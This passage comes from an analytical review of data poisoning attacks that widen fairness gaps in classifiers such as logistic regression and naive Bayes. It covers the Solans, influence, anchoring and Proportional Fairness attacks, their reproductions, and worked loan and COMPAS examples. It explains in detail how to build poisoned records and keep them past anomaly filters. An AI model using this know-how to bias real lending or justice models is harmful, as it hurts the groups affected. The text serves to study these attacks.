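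The first experiments use artificial data, which let Solans and colleagues vary how much disparity existed before the attack. For each of ten values of a separation parameter S, from 0 to 9, they generated 2,000 examples with two features. Each example was equally likely to get the favourable or unfavourable label, and its features were drawn from a different normal distribution for each label. A larger S put the centres of the two distributions further apart. They then assigned each example to a group at random, with probabilities that depended on its features, so the groups also became easier to tell apart as S grew.

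The experiments used half of each dataset for training, 30% for the attacker's validation set and 20% for testing. The attack targeted logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, and each reported result is an average over ten runs. The optimisation did not change group membership, which the attacker in the proof of Theorem 3 had to falsify. In these experiments, the attacker needed to know people's groups only in the validation set.

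The poisoned models were less fair than the clean ones at every level of separation S, and the effect was stronger when S was large. This is expected because the attack works by tilting a linear boundary, which can separate the groups only as far as their features differ. An attacker may therefore find it easier to amplify an existing disparity than to create one.

Solans and colleagues call the effect on accuracy "moderate". They publish their results as plots without tables, so the figures here are approximate. Across the ten datasets, with clean and poisoned models taken together, accuracy runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, and the signed statistical parity difference (disadvantaged minus advantaged) from about 0.2 down to −0.6. The two labels are equally common, so guessing would be right about half the time. If the lowest accuracies are averages for poisoned models and not just the result of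 variation between runs, the attack did more than moderate damage in some settings.

The false positive rate in the advantaged group rose considerably, as intended, but the false negative rate in the disadvantaged group unexpectedly fell. Disadvantaged people who deserved the favourable prediction therefore became more likely to get it. The gap between the groups still widened because the advantaged group gained more.

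Solans and colleagues suggest that this most likely results from the attack's aim of maintaining accuracy, but the attacker's loss does not include that aim. A simpler explanation is that the poisoned models gave favourable predictions more often to everyone, and especially to the advantaged group. That would fit both changes in the error rates.

### COMPAS, with varying amounts of poison

For a test on real data, Solans and colleagues used COMPAS records on 6,167 people, with 18 features each, and varied the amount of poison from about 5% to 30%. They describe "adding" a percentage of samples, which suggests that the percentage is the poisoning ratio ε, but they never define it. If they split COMPAS the same way as the synthetic data, the training set held about 3,080 people, and 20% poison meant about 620 invented records.

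When the attacker had full knowledge of the target, the model became steadily less fair as the amount of poison grew. Solans and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as more modest. Across the clean model and all the attacks, their plots show a signed parity difference from about −0.3 to −0.8. A value of −0.8 would mean, for example, that the model predicts "no rearrest" for 90% of the advantaged group and 10% of the disadvantaged one. The average odds difference runs from about −0.2 to −0.8. These negative values show that the sign error noted earlier is in the paper's formula for that measure, not in its description.

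Accuracy in the same comparison runs from about 0.65 down to 0.45. *Robustness of Fairness-Constrained Classification under Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2025–26 master's thesis by Ruiz Guinazu, reports that predicting "no rearrest" for everyone in a similar COMPAS sample of 6,150 people would be right 53% of the time, so a model at 0.45 would be plainly broken. The lowest values probably come from the attacks with partial knowledge or from the accuracy-targeted attack in the same plot, since Solans and colleagues note large accuracy losses only for partial knowledge.

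On COMPAS, unlike on the synthetic data, the false negative rate in the disadvantaged group generally rose. The poisoned models wrongly flagged more disadvantaged people who would not be rearrested and cleared more advantaged people who would be, which is the compensation pattern. The same attack can widen a gap by harming the disadvantaged group or by favouring the advantaged one, and a parity difference alone doesn't distinguish the two.

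### Attackers with partial knowledge

In the partial-knowledge version, the attacker designs the poisoned examples using a surrogate model and never queries the real one. The attacker is still fairly well informed, because they have representative data with the same features and group labels.

On COMPAS, this attack also made the model less fair, but its effect became erratic once the poison exceeded about 20%. In some cases the model became even less fair, but its accuracy fell so sharply that Solans and colleagues thought a developer could easily notice. The full-knowledge attack kept its steady trend over the same range. One likely reason is that poison tuned to the surrogate fits the real model less well as the two models diverge, although the experiments do not test this.

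Solans and colleagues then tested whether the attacker needs to know the target model's type. They optimised poisoned examples against logistic regression, added the same examples to the training data of five other kinds of model, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Model trained on the poison | Effect on fairness |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (the type attacked) | strong |
| Support vector machine, linear | strong |
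| Support vector machine, radial kernel (curved boundary) | strong |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | strong |
| Decision tree | weaker |
| Random forest | weaker |

The strong transfer to linear support vector machines is unsurprising, since they also fit a single straight boundary. The transfer to naive Bayes is more informative, because that method estimates the average and spread of each feature within each class and then calculates which class is more probable, rather than fitting a boundary. Mislabelled examples with unusual feature values would distort those estimates too, which may be why poison designed for a different method also works on naive Bayes.

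A decision tree splits the data repeatedly by whether a feature is above or below a threshold. A cluster of bad examples may affect only the branch where it lands, whereas in a linear model it tilts the boundary for everyone. Random forests average many trees, which probably dilutes the effect further. The poison still affected both, and an attacker who designed it for trees might do better.

These transfer experiments provide some of the paper's best evidence that disparity can grow with a limited loss of accuracy. Across the six model types, accuracy in Solans and colleagues' plots stays between about 0.60 and 0.66, while the signed parity difference runs from about −0.3 to −0.8. Anyone who knows the clean model's accuracy could see a loss of up to six points, but that loss is small compared with the change in the parity difference.

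COMPAS suits such an attack, however, because even a clean model is wrong about roughly a third of the people. When the groups are equal in size and have equal base rates, the gap can be at most twice the error rate, which is 0.68 at 66% accuracy and 0.80 at 60%. The COMPAS result therefore doesn't imply that the same attack could produce a comparable gap on an easier prediction task without an obvious loss of accuracy.

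### Comparison with an accuracy-targeted attack

Solans and colleagues also ran an accuracy-targeted attack against logistic regression on COMPAS, to test whether any sufficiently damaging poison would make a model less fair, even without the special loss. This attack affected fairness much less than their own did.

An accuracy-targeted attack uses the true labels in L_adv, so raising the loss makes the model wrong about people in general. With the invented labels, raising the loss makes it wrong in opposite directions for the two groups. The comparison therefore suggests that the relabelling causes most of the added disparity, rather than just the presence of optimised poison. However, it covers only one accuracy-targeted attack on one dataset, and other such attacks may hit one group harder.

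### A later test on five datasets

Mehrabi and colleagues also tested this loss against their own attacks. In a thesis, Ruiz Guinazu re-ran the attack on ordinary logistic regression with five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, bank marketing records and law students' bar exam results. Ruiz Guinazu used parts of the original code and added poison equal to 1%, 5% and 15% of the training set. Neither accuracy nor the gap in selection rates changed significantly, and the gap rose and fell with no consistent trend as the amount of poison increased.

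This weakens the case that the attack works reliably on ordinary classifiers but doesn't clearly refute it. The significance test pooled the datasets and compared ranks, so it could have missed a large effect confined to COMPAS, the only real dataset in the original paper. Solans and colleagues also used up to 30% poison and found that the effects grew with the amount.

It is also unclear how much poison the new experiments used. Ruiz Guinazu gives the three percentages but also describes optimising and injecting a single point in each run, and one point among thousands would barely move the decision boundary. Each run probably used more than one point, because the accuracy of a fairness-constrained model in the same experiments fell steadily as the stated percentage rose.

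The null result is not enough to support Ruiz Guinazu's conclusion that vulnerability to these attacks comes entirely from fairness constraints and not from logistic regression itself. The test could have missed a real effect, and the 2020 COMPAS results came from logistic regression without a fairness constraint.

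## Influence and anchoring attacks, and the attempts to reproduce them

Mehrabi and colleagues proposed two other attacks on fairness in the same year as Solans and colleagues. Their influence attack on fairness, like the Solans attack, follows a gradient through training, but it has a different objective and uses only two distinct poisoned records. Their anchoring attack uses no gradients. The attacker makes exact or near copies of real people's records and gives the copies the wrong label.

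Mehrabi and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. One wants to discredit a model, for example one that a government agency uses, by making it look unfair. This attacker wants people to notice the unfairness and doesn't mind if accuracy falls too. The other wants to profit from biased decisions, for example on loans, and needs accuracy to hold so that nobody investigates. The paper suggests anchoring for this second attacker, so its claim that accuracy stays intact rests mainly on that attack.

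### The influence attack

The gradient calculation is the one that Solans and colleagues used, but the attacker's objective is now

L_adv = ℓ_acc + λ × ℓ_fairness

where ℓ_fairness = (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) d(x_i).

Here ℓ_acc is the ordinary loss on the true labels, N is the number of people, and λ is a weight that the attacker chooses. Person i's group is z_i, which is taken here as 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the disadvantaged one, and z̄ is its average. The signed distance d(x_i) says how far the person is from the decision boundary, with positive values on the favourable side. The sum is the covariance between group and distance, and with this coding it simplifies to

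ℓ_fairness = z̄(1 − z̄) × (average distance in the advantaged group − average distance in the disadvantaged group).

Suppose 70% of applicants are men, with an average distance of 0.8, and the women's average is 0.3. The covariance is 0.21 × 0.5, or 0.105. If poisoning moves the averages to 1.0 and 0.0, the covariance doubles to 0.21. Mehrabi and colleagues took this measure from Zafar and colleagues, who had used it to make classifiers fairer by limiting it during training.

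Like Solans and colleagues' loss, the covariance is a proxy for the gap in decisions. Moving a woman's score from −5 to −6 raises it as much as moving her score from 0.5 to −0.5, although only the second move loses her the loan. The covariance also depends on group size through the factor z̄(1 − z̄), which is 0.25 when the groups are equal in size but 0.09 when one makes up a tenth of the population. At a given λ, the attack therefore puts less weight on disparity when one group is small, which is when dilution would make disparity easiest to hide.

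The attacker maximises both terms. With a small λ, the attacker mostly aims to make the model wrong, and with a very large λ, the attacker ignores accuracy. No positive λ rewards the attacker for preserving accuracy, which would require a minus sign in front of ℓ_acc. Mehrabi and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main comparison, so the influence attack there was designed to lower accuracy as well as widen the gap.

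Solans and colleagues optimised each poisoned record separately, whereas Mehrabi and colleagues optimised only two, following an attack on accuracy that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang published in 2018. The attacker randomly picks one advantaged person with the favourable label and one disadvantaged person with the unfavourable label, then fills the whole poison quota with copies of their records. When the attack adjusts one record, all its copies change with it.

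The attacker adds ε unfavourable copies for every favourable clean record, and ε favourable copies for every unfavourable clean record. Suppose a training set of 800 loans has 560 good borrowers and 240 bad ones. At ε = 0.1, the attacker adds 56 unfavourable copies of the disadvantaged record and 24 favourable copies of the advantaged one. At ε = 1, the attacker adds 560 and 240, so half of the poisoned training set consists of two records repeated hundreds of times.

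Both starting records keep their true labels. Solans and colleagues had warned against starting from correctly classified examples. The problem is worse with the hinge loss, which Mehrabi and colleagues used, because a record well on the correct side of the boundary gives the attack no gradient to follow. The random choice of starting records may therefore affect the result considerably.

### The anchoring attack

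Anchoring replaces the optimisation with a rule about where to put the poison. The attacker chooses two targets from the clean data, an advantaged person with the unfavourable label and a disadvantaged person with the favourable label. The attacker then adds records of advantaged people with the favourable label close to the first target, and records of disadvantaged people with the unfavourable label close to the second. The parameter τ sets the maximum distance between a target and its poisoned records. Mehrabi and colleagues set τ to 0 in their experiments, so each poisoned record begins as a copy of a real one with the label reversed.

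An invented example shows how this tilts the boundary. A bank has records of 400 past loans, each with two features. Income is +1 for high earners and −1 for low earners, and the second feature is +1 for the advantaged group and −1 for the disadvantaged group. In both groups, 90% of high earners and 10% of low earners repaid. The attacker adds 40 copies of each of two data points, so ε = 80/400 = 0.2. The last two columns give logistic regression's predicted probability of repayment.

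| Applicants | Repaid | Defaulted | Copies added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, high income | 90 | 10 | none | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Advantaged, low income | 10 | 90 | 40 marked "repaid" | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Disadvantaged, high income | 90 | 10 | 40 marked "defaulted" | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Disadvantaged, low income | 10 | 90 | none | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Before the attack, the model's score is 2.20 × income. After it, the score is 1.39 × income + 0.80 × group. In the poison, all the low earners who repaid are advantaged, and all the high earners who defaulted are disadvantaged. The learner can fit these records better by relying less on income and more on group. The decision boundary moves from an income of 0 for everyone to −0.58 for the advantaged group and +0.58 for the disadvantaged group.

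None of the 400 people gets a different decision, so both the accuracy and the gap are unchanged on these records. The attack affects new applicants whose incomes are in between. At an income of 0.3, the clean model approves applicants from both groups, while the poisoned model refuses those in the disadvantaged group. At −0.3, the clean model refuses both groups, while the poisoned model approves applicants in the advantaged group. This is the compensation pattern, and it reduces accuracy only slightly because the changed decisions are so close to the original boundary.

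Once the attacker adds more than 80 copies at each place (ε above 0.4), the false labels there outnumber the true ones, and the model approves everyone in the advantaged group and refuses everyone in the disadvantaged group. The statistical parity difference on the 400 clean records rises from 0 to 1, and accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. The effect of anchoring on accuracy can thus depend on whether the poison only shifts the boundary near the targets or outnumbers the genuine records around them.

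The effect of the attack also depends on the loss function. If the learner minimises the hinge loss on the same four clusters, with no penalty on large weights, the boundary does not move until there are more than 80 copies. The model then switches abruptly to ignoring income and deciding by group alone. In real data, where people are spread out, the change would probably come in smaller steps, but two researchers who run the same attack with different losses could still see quite different effects at the same ε.

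Mehrabi and colleagues tested two ways of choosing targets. Random anchoring picks them uniformly at random from the eligible people. Non-random anchoring picks the eligible person with the most others of the same group and label within a distance σ. Poison placed near that person can affect more people, but Mehrabi and colleagues say it may sometimes work less well because it also has more genuine records to counteract.

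Anchoring is much easier to carry out than the influence attack. The attacker needs only records with their labels and groups, not the model or its gradients, and the attack runs much faster. It also works on learners without gradients, which is why Chan and Tong could re-test it in 2025 on four types of model.

### Keeping the poison inside the filter

A developer may remove unusual records before training, and poison removed this way has no effect. Mehrabi and colleagues therefore confine their poison to a feasible set, the points that an anomaly detector would accept. After each update, the attack moves any poisoned record outside this set to the nearest point inside it.

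*[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2022), one of three attempts to reproduce the work, describes two such filters. The L2 filter removes records that are too far from their class's centroid, which is the average position of all records with that label. The slab filter also measures distance from the centroid, but only along the line that joins the two classes' centroids.

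Suppose the centroid of the favourable class is at (2, 0), that of the unfavourable class is at (−2, 0), and both filters allow a distance of 4. A gradient step has moved a poisoned record with the unfavourable label to (5, 3). It is now 7.6 from its centroid, so the L2 filter would reject it, and the nearest point that filter accepts is about (1.7, 1.6). The slab filter ignores the vertical direction, so an attacker facing only that filter could push a record upwards without limit. Here it requires only that the first coordinate be no more than 2, so the record can move to (2, 3).

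The attack recalculates the feasible set from the clean and poisoned data together, so the poison shifts the centroids. In the training set of 800 loans at ε = 1, the unfavourable class contains 240 genuine records and 560 copies of a single poisoned one. Its centroid lies 70% of the way from the genuine average to the poison. By the filter's measure, the poison is more typical of the class than the average genuine record. At ε = 0.1 the centroid moves only about a fifth of the way, and the filter does constrain the attack.

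Even with τ = 0, the constraint can also move the poison in an anchoring attack away from its target. A disadvantaged borrower with an excellent record may be close to the centroid of good borrowers but far from that of bad ones. When the attacker copies this borrower's record and reverses the label, the filter compares the copy with the bad borrowers and may reject it, in which case the attack has to move the copy. Neither filter looks for duplicates, but a developer who searched for identical records with conflicting labels would easily find the poison unless the attacker varied it, for example with a τ above 0.

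### Five attacks on three datasets

Mehrabi and colleagues compared five attacks: the influence attack on fairness, random anchoring, non-random anchoring, Koh and colleagues' accuracy-targeted attack, and an attack using Solans and colleagues' loss. They tested them on German Credit, COMPAS and Drug Consumption, using 80% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. They varied ε up to 1 and measured test error, statistical parity difference and equal opportunity difference.

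Gender was the group attribute throughout, and the models could also use it as an input. The feature lists for COMPAS and Drug Consumption include sex or gender, and the German Credit models used all 20 attributes, one of which combines sex with marital status. Changing a single weight can make a linear model that receives gender directly treat men and women differently, as in the example of the 400 loans. A lender that left gender out might be harder to attack, because the poison would have to work through other features that differ between men and women.

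Mehrabi and colleagues present their results only in plots, not in a table. They report that the influence attack on fairness widened the gaps more than any other attack, and that anchoring beat Solans and colleagues' loss in most cases. Koh and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy very effectively but had little effect on the fairness measures, which agrees with Solans and colleagues' comparison on COMPAS.

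Poisoning can greatly reduce a model's accuracy without widening the gap between groups. If a poisoned model approves everyone, or refuses everyone, it may be wrong about half of the people, yet both groups have the same selection rate and the same true positive rate. Errors widen the gap only if they fall unevenly on the groups, and attacks that target accuracy are not designed to cause that.

For their comparison with Solans and colleagues, Mehrabi and colleagues took only the loss from that attack and put it into Koh and colleagues' procedure, which uses many copies of two poisoned records. They chose this procedure because they had found it effective at maximising a loss. Their result therefore suggests that the covariance works better than Solans and colleagues' loss within that procedure, but it provides little evidence about the original attack, in which every poisoned record could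 move separately.

The experiments also favour the gradient-based attacks over anchoring. In the formulas, the attacker maximises L_adv on the test set, and Mehrabi and colleagues split the data only into training and test sets. If the experiments followed the formulas, they chose the influence attack's poison to do the most harm to the same people on whom they then measured the harm. Solans and colleagues avoided this by giving the attacker a separate validation set. The German Credit test set has only 200 people, so some of the measured effect may not carry over to anyone else. Anchoring selects its targets without using the test set, which could explain part of the influence attack's lead.

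In a further experiment, they varied λ. Higher values widened the gaps more, and with low values the attack behaved like Koh and colleagues' accuracy-targeted one. The changes were larger at ε = 1 than at ε = 0.1, so the evidence that an attacker can tune the balance between reducing accuracy and widening the gaps is strongest when the attacker supplies half of the training data.

Mehrabi and colleagues call anchoring suitable for an attacker who wants to "subtly harm accuracy" while harming fairness effectively. They accept that it can do more damage, but say it is less likely to lower accuracy by a large amount on real datasets. They base this on three datasets and one kind of loss, and give no argument for why it should hold elsewhere. In the example of the 400 loans, the claim fails once ε passes 0.4, which is well within the range they tested.

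### Three attempts to reproduce the results

Three teams tried to reproduce the paper and reached different verdicts. All three published their reports in 2022, two of them in the same May issue of *ReScience C*, a journal for replications. At least one team did the work for FACT, a master's course at the University of Amsterdam. The other two may have as well, since their code repositories have "FACT" in their names.

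Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, tried to reproduce the original paper for the ML Reproducibility Challenge 2021, which invites researchers to re-test published papers. They could not reproduce the results from the paper alone, and had difficulty even with the original code. After rewriting part of the code and making numerous assumptions, they obtained similar results that supported three of the paper's five main claims. That count does not show whether anchoring's mild effect on accuracy was among the three.

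They also replaced the rule for deciding when an attack stops, and found that this changed how effective the attacks were. A gradient attack produces thousands of versions of the poison, and the stopping rule determines which one is used. Suppose that the model has an accuracy of 74% and a gap of 0.30 after 1,000 steps, and an accuracy of 68% and a gap of 0.22 after 2,000 steps. If the attacker chooses the version with the lowest accuracy, the one from step 2,000, the attack looks mainly harmful to accuracy. If the attacker chooses the version with the widest gap, the one from step 1,000, the same attack looks mainly harmful to fairness.

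The effect could be larger still for random anchoring, because the printed algorithm draws new targets in every round. If the gap averaged 0.20 across draws, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a researcher who ran 100 rounds and kept the one with the widest gap would report about 0.33. A real attacker could make the same selection only by retraining a good copy of the target model many times. The code that Tafuro's team released, *Reproducibility of Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, has a setting for the stopping method, and all the example commands set it to accuracy.

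Nalmpantis and colleagues tested three claims: that both attacks harm fairness and outperform existing attacks, that anchoring harms fairness but hardly affects performance, and that the influence attack lets an attacker control the trade-off between harming fairness and harming performance. In their summary, they say they confirmed most of the original claims and supplied "extended errata and explanations for the rest".

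In the conclusions on their conference poster, Nalmpantis and colleagues report that both attacks affect fairness more than competing ones do, and that λ controls the influence attack's effect on performance. These are the first and third claims. The conclusions do not mention the second, that anchoring hardly affects performance. This was probably the claim they could not fully confirm, although they may have left it out for lack of space. It is the most important of the three for a reader who wants to know whether accuracy stays intact.

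They also reversed the influence attack. If maximising the covariance widens a gap, changing the sign of λ should narrow it, and some value of λ should bring it to zero. They describe the result as a perfectly fair system, which is an overstatement. With a finite number of people, the gap changes in jumps and can skip over zero. A model with no statistical parity difference can still have unequal true positive rates. If only the sign of λ changes, the accuracy term still pushes the model towards more mistakes, so the fairer model could also be inaccurate.

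The third team, Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022), in *[¬Re] Reproducibility Study of ’Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks’*, marked its replication as unsuccessful by putting the logical sign for "not" before "Re" in the title. The mark covers the whole replication, so it counts against the reliability of the published results in general but does not refer specifically to anchoring's effect on accuracy. A team can also fail to match a paper's results and still see gaps widen.

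### Why the verdicts differ

Some of the disagreement may come from how the teams counted claims. Tafuro and colleagues divided the paper into five claims and supported three, or 60%. Nalmpantis and colleagues divided it into three claims, and if they confirmed two, their rate was 67%. "Three out of five" and "most" could therefore describe much the same results. Kirca and colleagues may have disagreed with the others about what they observed, or may have set a stricter standard for success. Because the original results are plots, a team that wanted to check its own figures had to compare curves by eye, and the paper gives no criterion for how closely they should match.

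Mehrabi and colleagues also do not specify the anomaly filter or how strict it is, the step size, the radius σ that defines a crowded target, or the stopping rule, so anyone repeating the work has to choose them. Each choice can change where the poison ends up. Nalmpantis and colleagues count a list of all the missing details among their main contributions.

The published descriptions of the original attack and Nalmpantis and colleagues' version differ in at least two ways. First, Mehrabi and colleagues used the hinge loss, while Nalmpantis and colleagues list binary cross-entropy, another name for the logistic loss, as the accuracy term. In the 400-loan example, the same 40 copies have very different effects under the two losses. Second, Mehrabi and colleagues' algorithm trains the model on all the clean data plus the poison, whereas Nalmpantis and colleagues train it on what remains after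 the filter has removed outliers from both. With a lot of poison, such a filter may discard genuine records and keep the false ones, which would make the attack look stronger.

Differences in data preparation may also explain why the results differ. Tafuro and colleagues wrote their own scripts to process the three datasets. The covariance is measured in units of distance, so scaling the features differently changes what λ = 1 means. Scaling also affects which targets are crowded, because that depends on distances. Mehrabi and colleagues' feature list for Drug Consumption includes each record's ID number, which is unrelated to drug use but could dominate the distances if nobody rescaled it.

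The coding of gender could matter most, because it can reverse the direction of the influence attack. *Reproducibility of Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* codes men as 0 and women as 1. If men are the advantaged group, maximising the covariance under that coding, with a positive λ, raises women's scores relative to men's, so a team would have to reverse a sign to get the intended attack. Mehrabi and colleagues do not say which coding they used. A mistake might not show in the plots, because both fairness measures are absolute values. As the poison increased, a gap in men's favour would shrink to zero and then grow in women's favour, so at high ε the attack would seem to have worked.

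## Poisoning without gradients, and what large disparities cost in accuracy

Anchoring places all its poison at two targets, whatever the model predicts. In November 2025 Chan and Tong published the Proportional Fairness Attack, which also needs no gradients but adapts to the model's predictions. The attacker trains a surrogate model, finds people whose predicted labels do not match their group, and adds copies of their records with the matching label. The attack produces much larger gaps between groups than anchoring does, but in most of Chan and Tong's tests it also reduces accuracy far more.

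### Choosing whom to copy

Let s be 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the disadvantaged one. The attacker would like a model that always predicts s, giving everyone in the advantaged group the favourable prediction and everyone else the unfavourable one. The statistical parity and equalised odds differences are then both 1. The attacker works towards this in batches:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean data and the poison added so far.
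2. Choose one of the two groups.
3. Find the members of that group whose prediction differs from s.
4. Copy a random selection of their records, label the copies s, and add them to the training set.

At a bank, the attacker would poison the data with advantaged applicants whom the model would refuse, labeled as having repaid, and disadvantaged applicants whom it would approve, labeled as having defaulted. If step 3 finds nobody, the attacker invents records with random feature values.

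The rule for step 2 does not work as printed. Chan and Tong define each group's margin as, in effect, the share of the training set that is in the group and labelled 1, minus the share that is in the group and labelled 0. The attacker is supposed to choose the group whose poison would increase the difference between the margins more. But n advantaged records labelled 1 increase the difference by as much as n disadvantaged records labelled 0, so the two options always tie and the pseudocode defaults to the disadvantaged group. The experiments probably used a different rule, because one of the German Credit results requires many extra positive predictions, which poison labelled 0 is unlikely to cause.

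The attacker repeats the procedure to produce 100 candidate sets of poison and keeps the one with the best score. The score is the percentage change in disparity plus a weighted percentage change in accuracy. In the main experiments, a fall in accuracy has a weight of 1, but disparity starts from a much smaller base. If the clean model has a gap of 0.2 and an accuracy of 0.66, widening the gap by 0.01 is a 5% change, and so is losing 3.3 points of accuracy, so the attacker would accept losing about three points to widen the gap by that much.

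This attacker needs to know a lot. Chan and Tong assume the attacker has the whole training set, and they leave to future work the case where the surrogate differs from the real model.

### A guarantee for naive Bayes

Chan and Tong prove that enough poison of this general kind will make a naive Bayes classifier predict by group alone. To classify a person from group s with features x₁, x₂ and so on, naive Bayes calculates a score for each label y,

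P(Y=y) × P(S=s | Y=y) × P(x₁ | Y=y) × P(x₂ | Y=y) × …,

and predicts the label with the higher score. The theorem compares the two scores factor by factor. The attacker adds enough of each label to make the two labels equally common, so the first factor is the same for both. The theorem assumes that the poisoned features become unrelated to the label as the poison accumulates, so the feature factors also cancel. Only the group factor is left. Every poisoned record has a label that matches its group, so the ratio of P(S=s | Y=s) to P(S=s | Y=1−s) grows without limit, and eventually the group alone decides.

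Chan and Tong's counts for COMPAS show how slowly this can happen. Their training set has 5,771 people. In the advantaged group, 717 have the favourable label ("no rearrest") and 378 do not. In the disadvantaged group, 2,460 have it and 2,216 do not. The table shows how strongly each group is associated with its matching label after the attacker has balanced the labels.

| Poisoning ratio ε | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
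|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 1 | 8.8 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 77 to 1 | 13 to 1 |

At ε = 1, the model would still predict "no rearrest" for a disadvantaged defendant whose other features favour that outcome by three to one. The theorem requires unlimited poison, while the attack's definition caps ε at 1. Balancing the labels alone requires an ε of about 0.1 on COMPAS and Drug Consumption and 0.4 on German Credit, so the theorem's conditions cannot hold at smaller values of ε.

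The attack in the experiments also departs from the theorem because it copies real people, whereas Chan and Tong prove that features drawn uniformly at random become unrelated to the label. On COMPAS, the attack would tend to copy advantaged defendants with many prior offences and label them "no rearrest", and copy disadvantaged defendants with few priors and label them "rearrest". With enough copies, the model could learn that a long criminal record predicts no rearrest.

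### Results with half the training data poisoned

Chan and Tong used German Credit, Drug Consumption and COMPAS, with gender as both the group attribute and a model input. They set aside 80% of each dataset for training, as Mehrabi and colleagues did. They attacked four types of model: Gaussian naive Bayes, logistic regression, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a person by a vote among the most similar training examples. The table shows how the new attack changed accuracy and the statistical parity difference at ε = 1.

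| Model | German Credit | Drug Consumption | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −0.410 / +0.273 | −0.405 / +0.776 | −0.419 / +0.776 |
| Logistic regression | −0.235 / +0.782 | −0.244 / +0.787 | −0.281 / +0.768 |
| Decision tree | −0.215 / +0.637 | −0.205 / +0.575 | −0.306 / +0.775 |
| Nearest neighbours | −0.185 / +0.152 | −0.249 / +0.672 | −0.044 / +0.114 |

In their abstract, Chan and Tong describe their attack's effect on accuracy as "comparable or only slightly worse" than that of existing attacks. In 11 of these 12 settings, the new attack lowered accuracy more than any version of anchoring, usually by a wide margin. The exception is nearest neighbours on COMPAS, where it also widened the gap least. In the body of the paper, Chan and Tong acknowledge that their method generally loses the most accuracy.

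They compared it only with anchoring, so the results do not show whether it beats the gradient-based attacks. For random anchoring, they also generated 100 candidates and chose one either for accuracy or for disparity. Non-random anchoring gave identical results under both selection rules, probably because it picks the same targets every time. The averages below cover all 12 settings.

| Attack | Logistic regression on COMPAS: accuracy / parity | Average: accuracy / parity |
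|---|---|---|
| Random anchoring, chosen for accuracy | −0.003 / +0.155 | −0.03 / 0.00 |
| Non-random anchoring | −0.028 / +0.195 | −0.06 / +0.03 |
| Random anchoring, chosen for disparity | −0.134 / +0.608 | −0.08 / +0.16 |
| Proportional Fairness Attack | −0.281 / +0.768 | −0.27 / +0.59 |

The first row is the clearest case of disparity rising while accuracy holds. On COMPAS, random anchoring widened the gap by 0.155 and the equalised odds difference by 0.336. Accuracy fell by 0.003, or about four people in a test set of some 1,440. But the attack's average effect on statistical parity across all the settings was almost zero.

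The first and third rows use the same attack and differ only in which candidate Chan and Tong kept. On COMPAS, that choice changes the added disparity from 0.155 to 0.608 and the accuracy loss from 0.3 to 13.4 points. Mehrabi and colleagues' claim that anchoring harms accuracy only subtly holds only for some choices of target. Tafuro's team had already found that the stopping rule affects the results, and the choice of candidate matters at least as much here.

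Increasing the disparity also takes away proportionally more accuracy when the disparity is already large. In the COMPAS column, the gap widens by 0.453 from the first row to the third, while accuracy falls by 0.131. From the third row to the fourth, the gap widens by only another 0.160, but accuracy falls by 0.147. These are separate attacks, so the figures do not trace a single curve.

Anchoring made models fairer in 10 of 36 cases (three versions in each of 12 settings), reducing both the statistical parity and equalised odds differences. Eight of those cases involved decision trees or nearest neighbours. The largest fall in the parity difference was 0.142, for a decision tree on German Credit. As with the Solans attack, the poison may affect only one small branch of a tree, and a nearest-neighbours model uses the copies only when classifying people who resemble them. The new attack copies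 many different people, which may be why it works on trees.

Some of anchoring's failures may come from how Chan and Tong implemented it. Mehrabi and colleagues add more copies of whichever label is rarer, whereas Chan and Tong describe keeping the label proportions unchanged. On German Credit, where about 30% of records have label 1, about 30% of Chan and Tong's copies therefore have that label, instead of the 70% in Mehrabi and colleagues' method.

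German Credit raises two further problems. First, the dataset contains 300 bad credit records and 700 good ones, so label 1 apparently means bad credit, and the "advantaged" group is the one with more bad borrowers. This does not affect the size of the gaps, because swapping the labels leaves both measures unchanged. Second, Chan and Tong describe choosing among the candidates with a separate held-out set, but the 800 training records and 200 test records already make up the whole dataset. If they chose candidates on the test set, chance differences among those 200 people would make the chosen attacks look stronger.

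### The accuracy of predicting by group alone

A model that predicts only by group is right about advantaged people with the favourable label and disadvantaged people with the unfavourable one. If b is a group's base rate, its accuracy is

P(advantaged) × b_adv + P(disadvantaged) × (1 − b_dis).

Chan and Tong's description of their datasets provides the figures.

| | German Credit | Drug Consumption | COMPAS |
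|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group's share | 32% | 50% | 19% |
| Positive labels, advantaged | 36% | 64% | 65% |
| Positive labels, disadvantaged | 27% | 46% | 53% |
| Accuracy of predicting by group | 62% | 59% | 51% |

A model with a statistical parity difference of 1, in the direction the attacker wants, predicts by group alone, so it has the accuracy in the last row. On German Credit and COMPAS, it would be less accurate than a model that gave everyone the more common label. A COMPAS model that started at 66% accuracy would lose about 15 points, and a more accurate model would lose more.

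The same reasoning applies to smaller gaps. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that a group's error rate is at least the difference between its selection rate and its base rate. If 53% of a group deserve the favourable prediction and the model gives it to 20%, the model must be wrong about at least 33% of the group. They used this to show that a model with equal selection rates must make errors when base rates differ. The result also extends the earlier cap on the gap to groups of any size and base rate, because the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the amount by which the gap exceeds the difference in base rates.

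On COMPAS, approving more of the advantaged group widens the gap with the least loss of accuracy, because that group is small. Once its selection rate reaches 100%, the gap can widen further only if the model refuses more of the disadvantaged group, which loses over four times as much accuracy for the same increase in the gap. The highest accuracy any model could have is 93% at a gap of 0.47, 70% at 0.77, 59% at 0.90 and 51% at 1. No model with a gap above about 0.81 can reach 66% accuracy. These limits assume that the model makes no other mistakes, so a real model would start to lose accuracy at smaller gaps.

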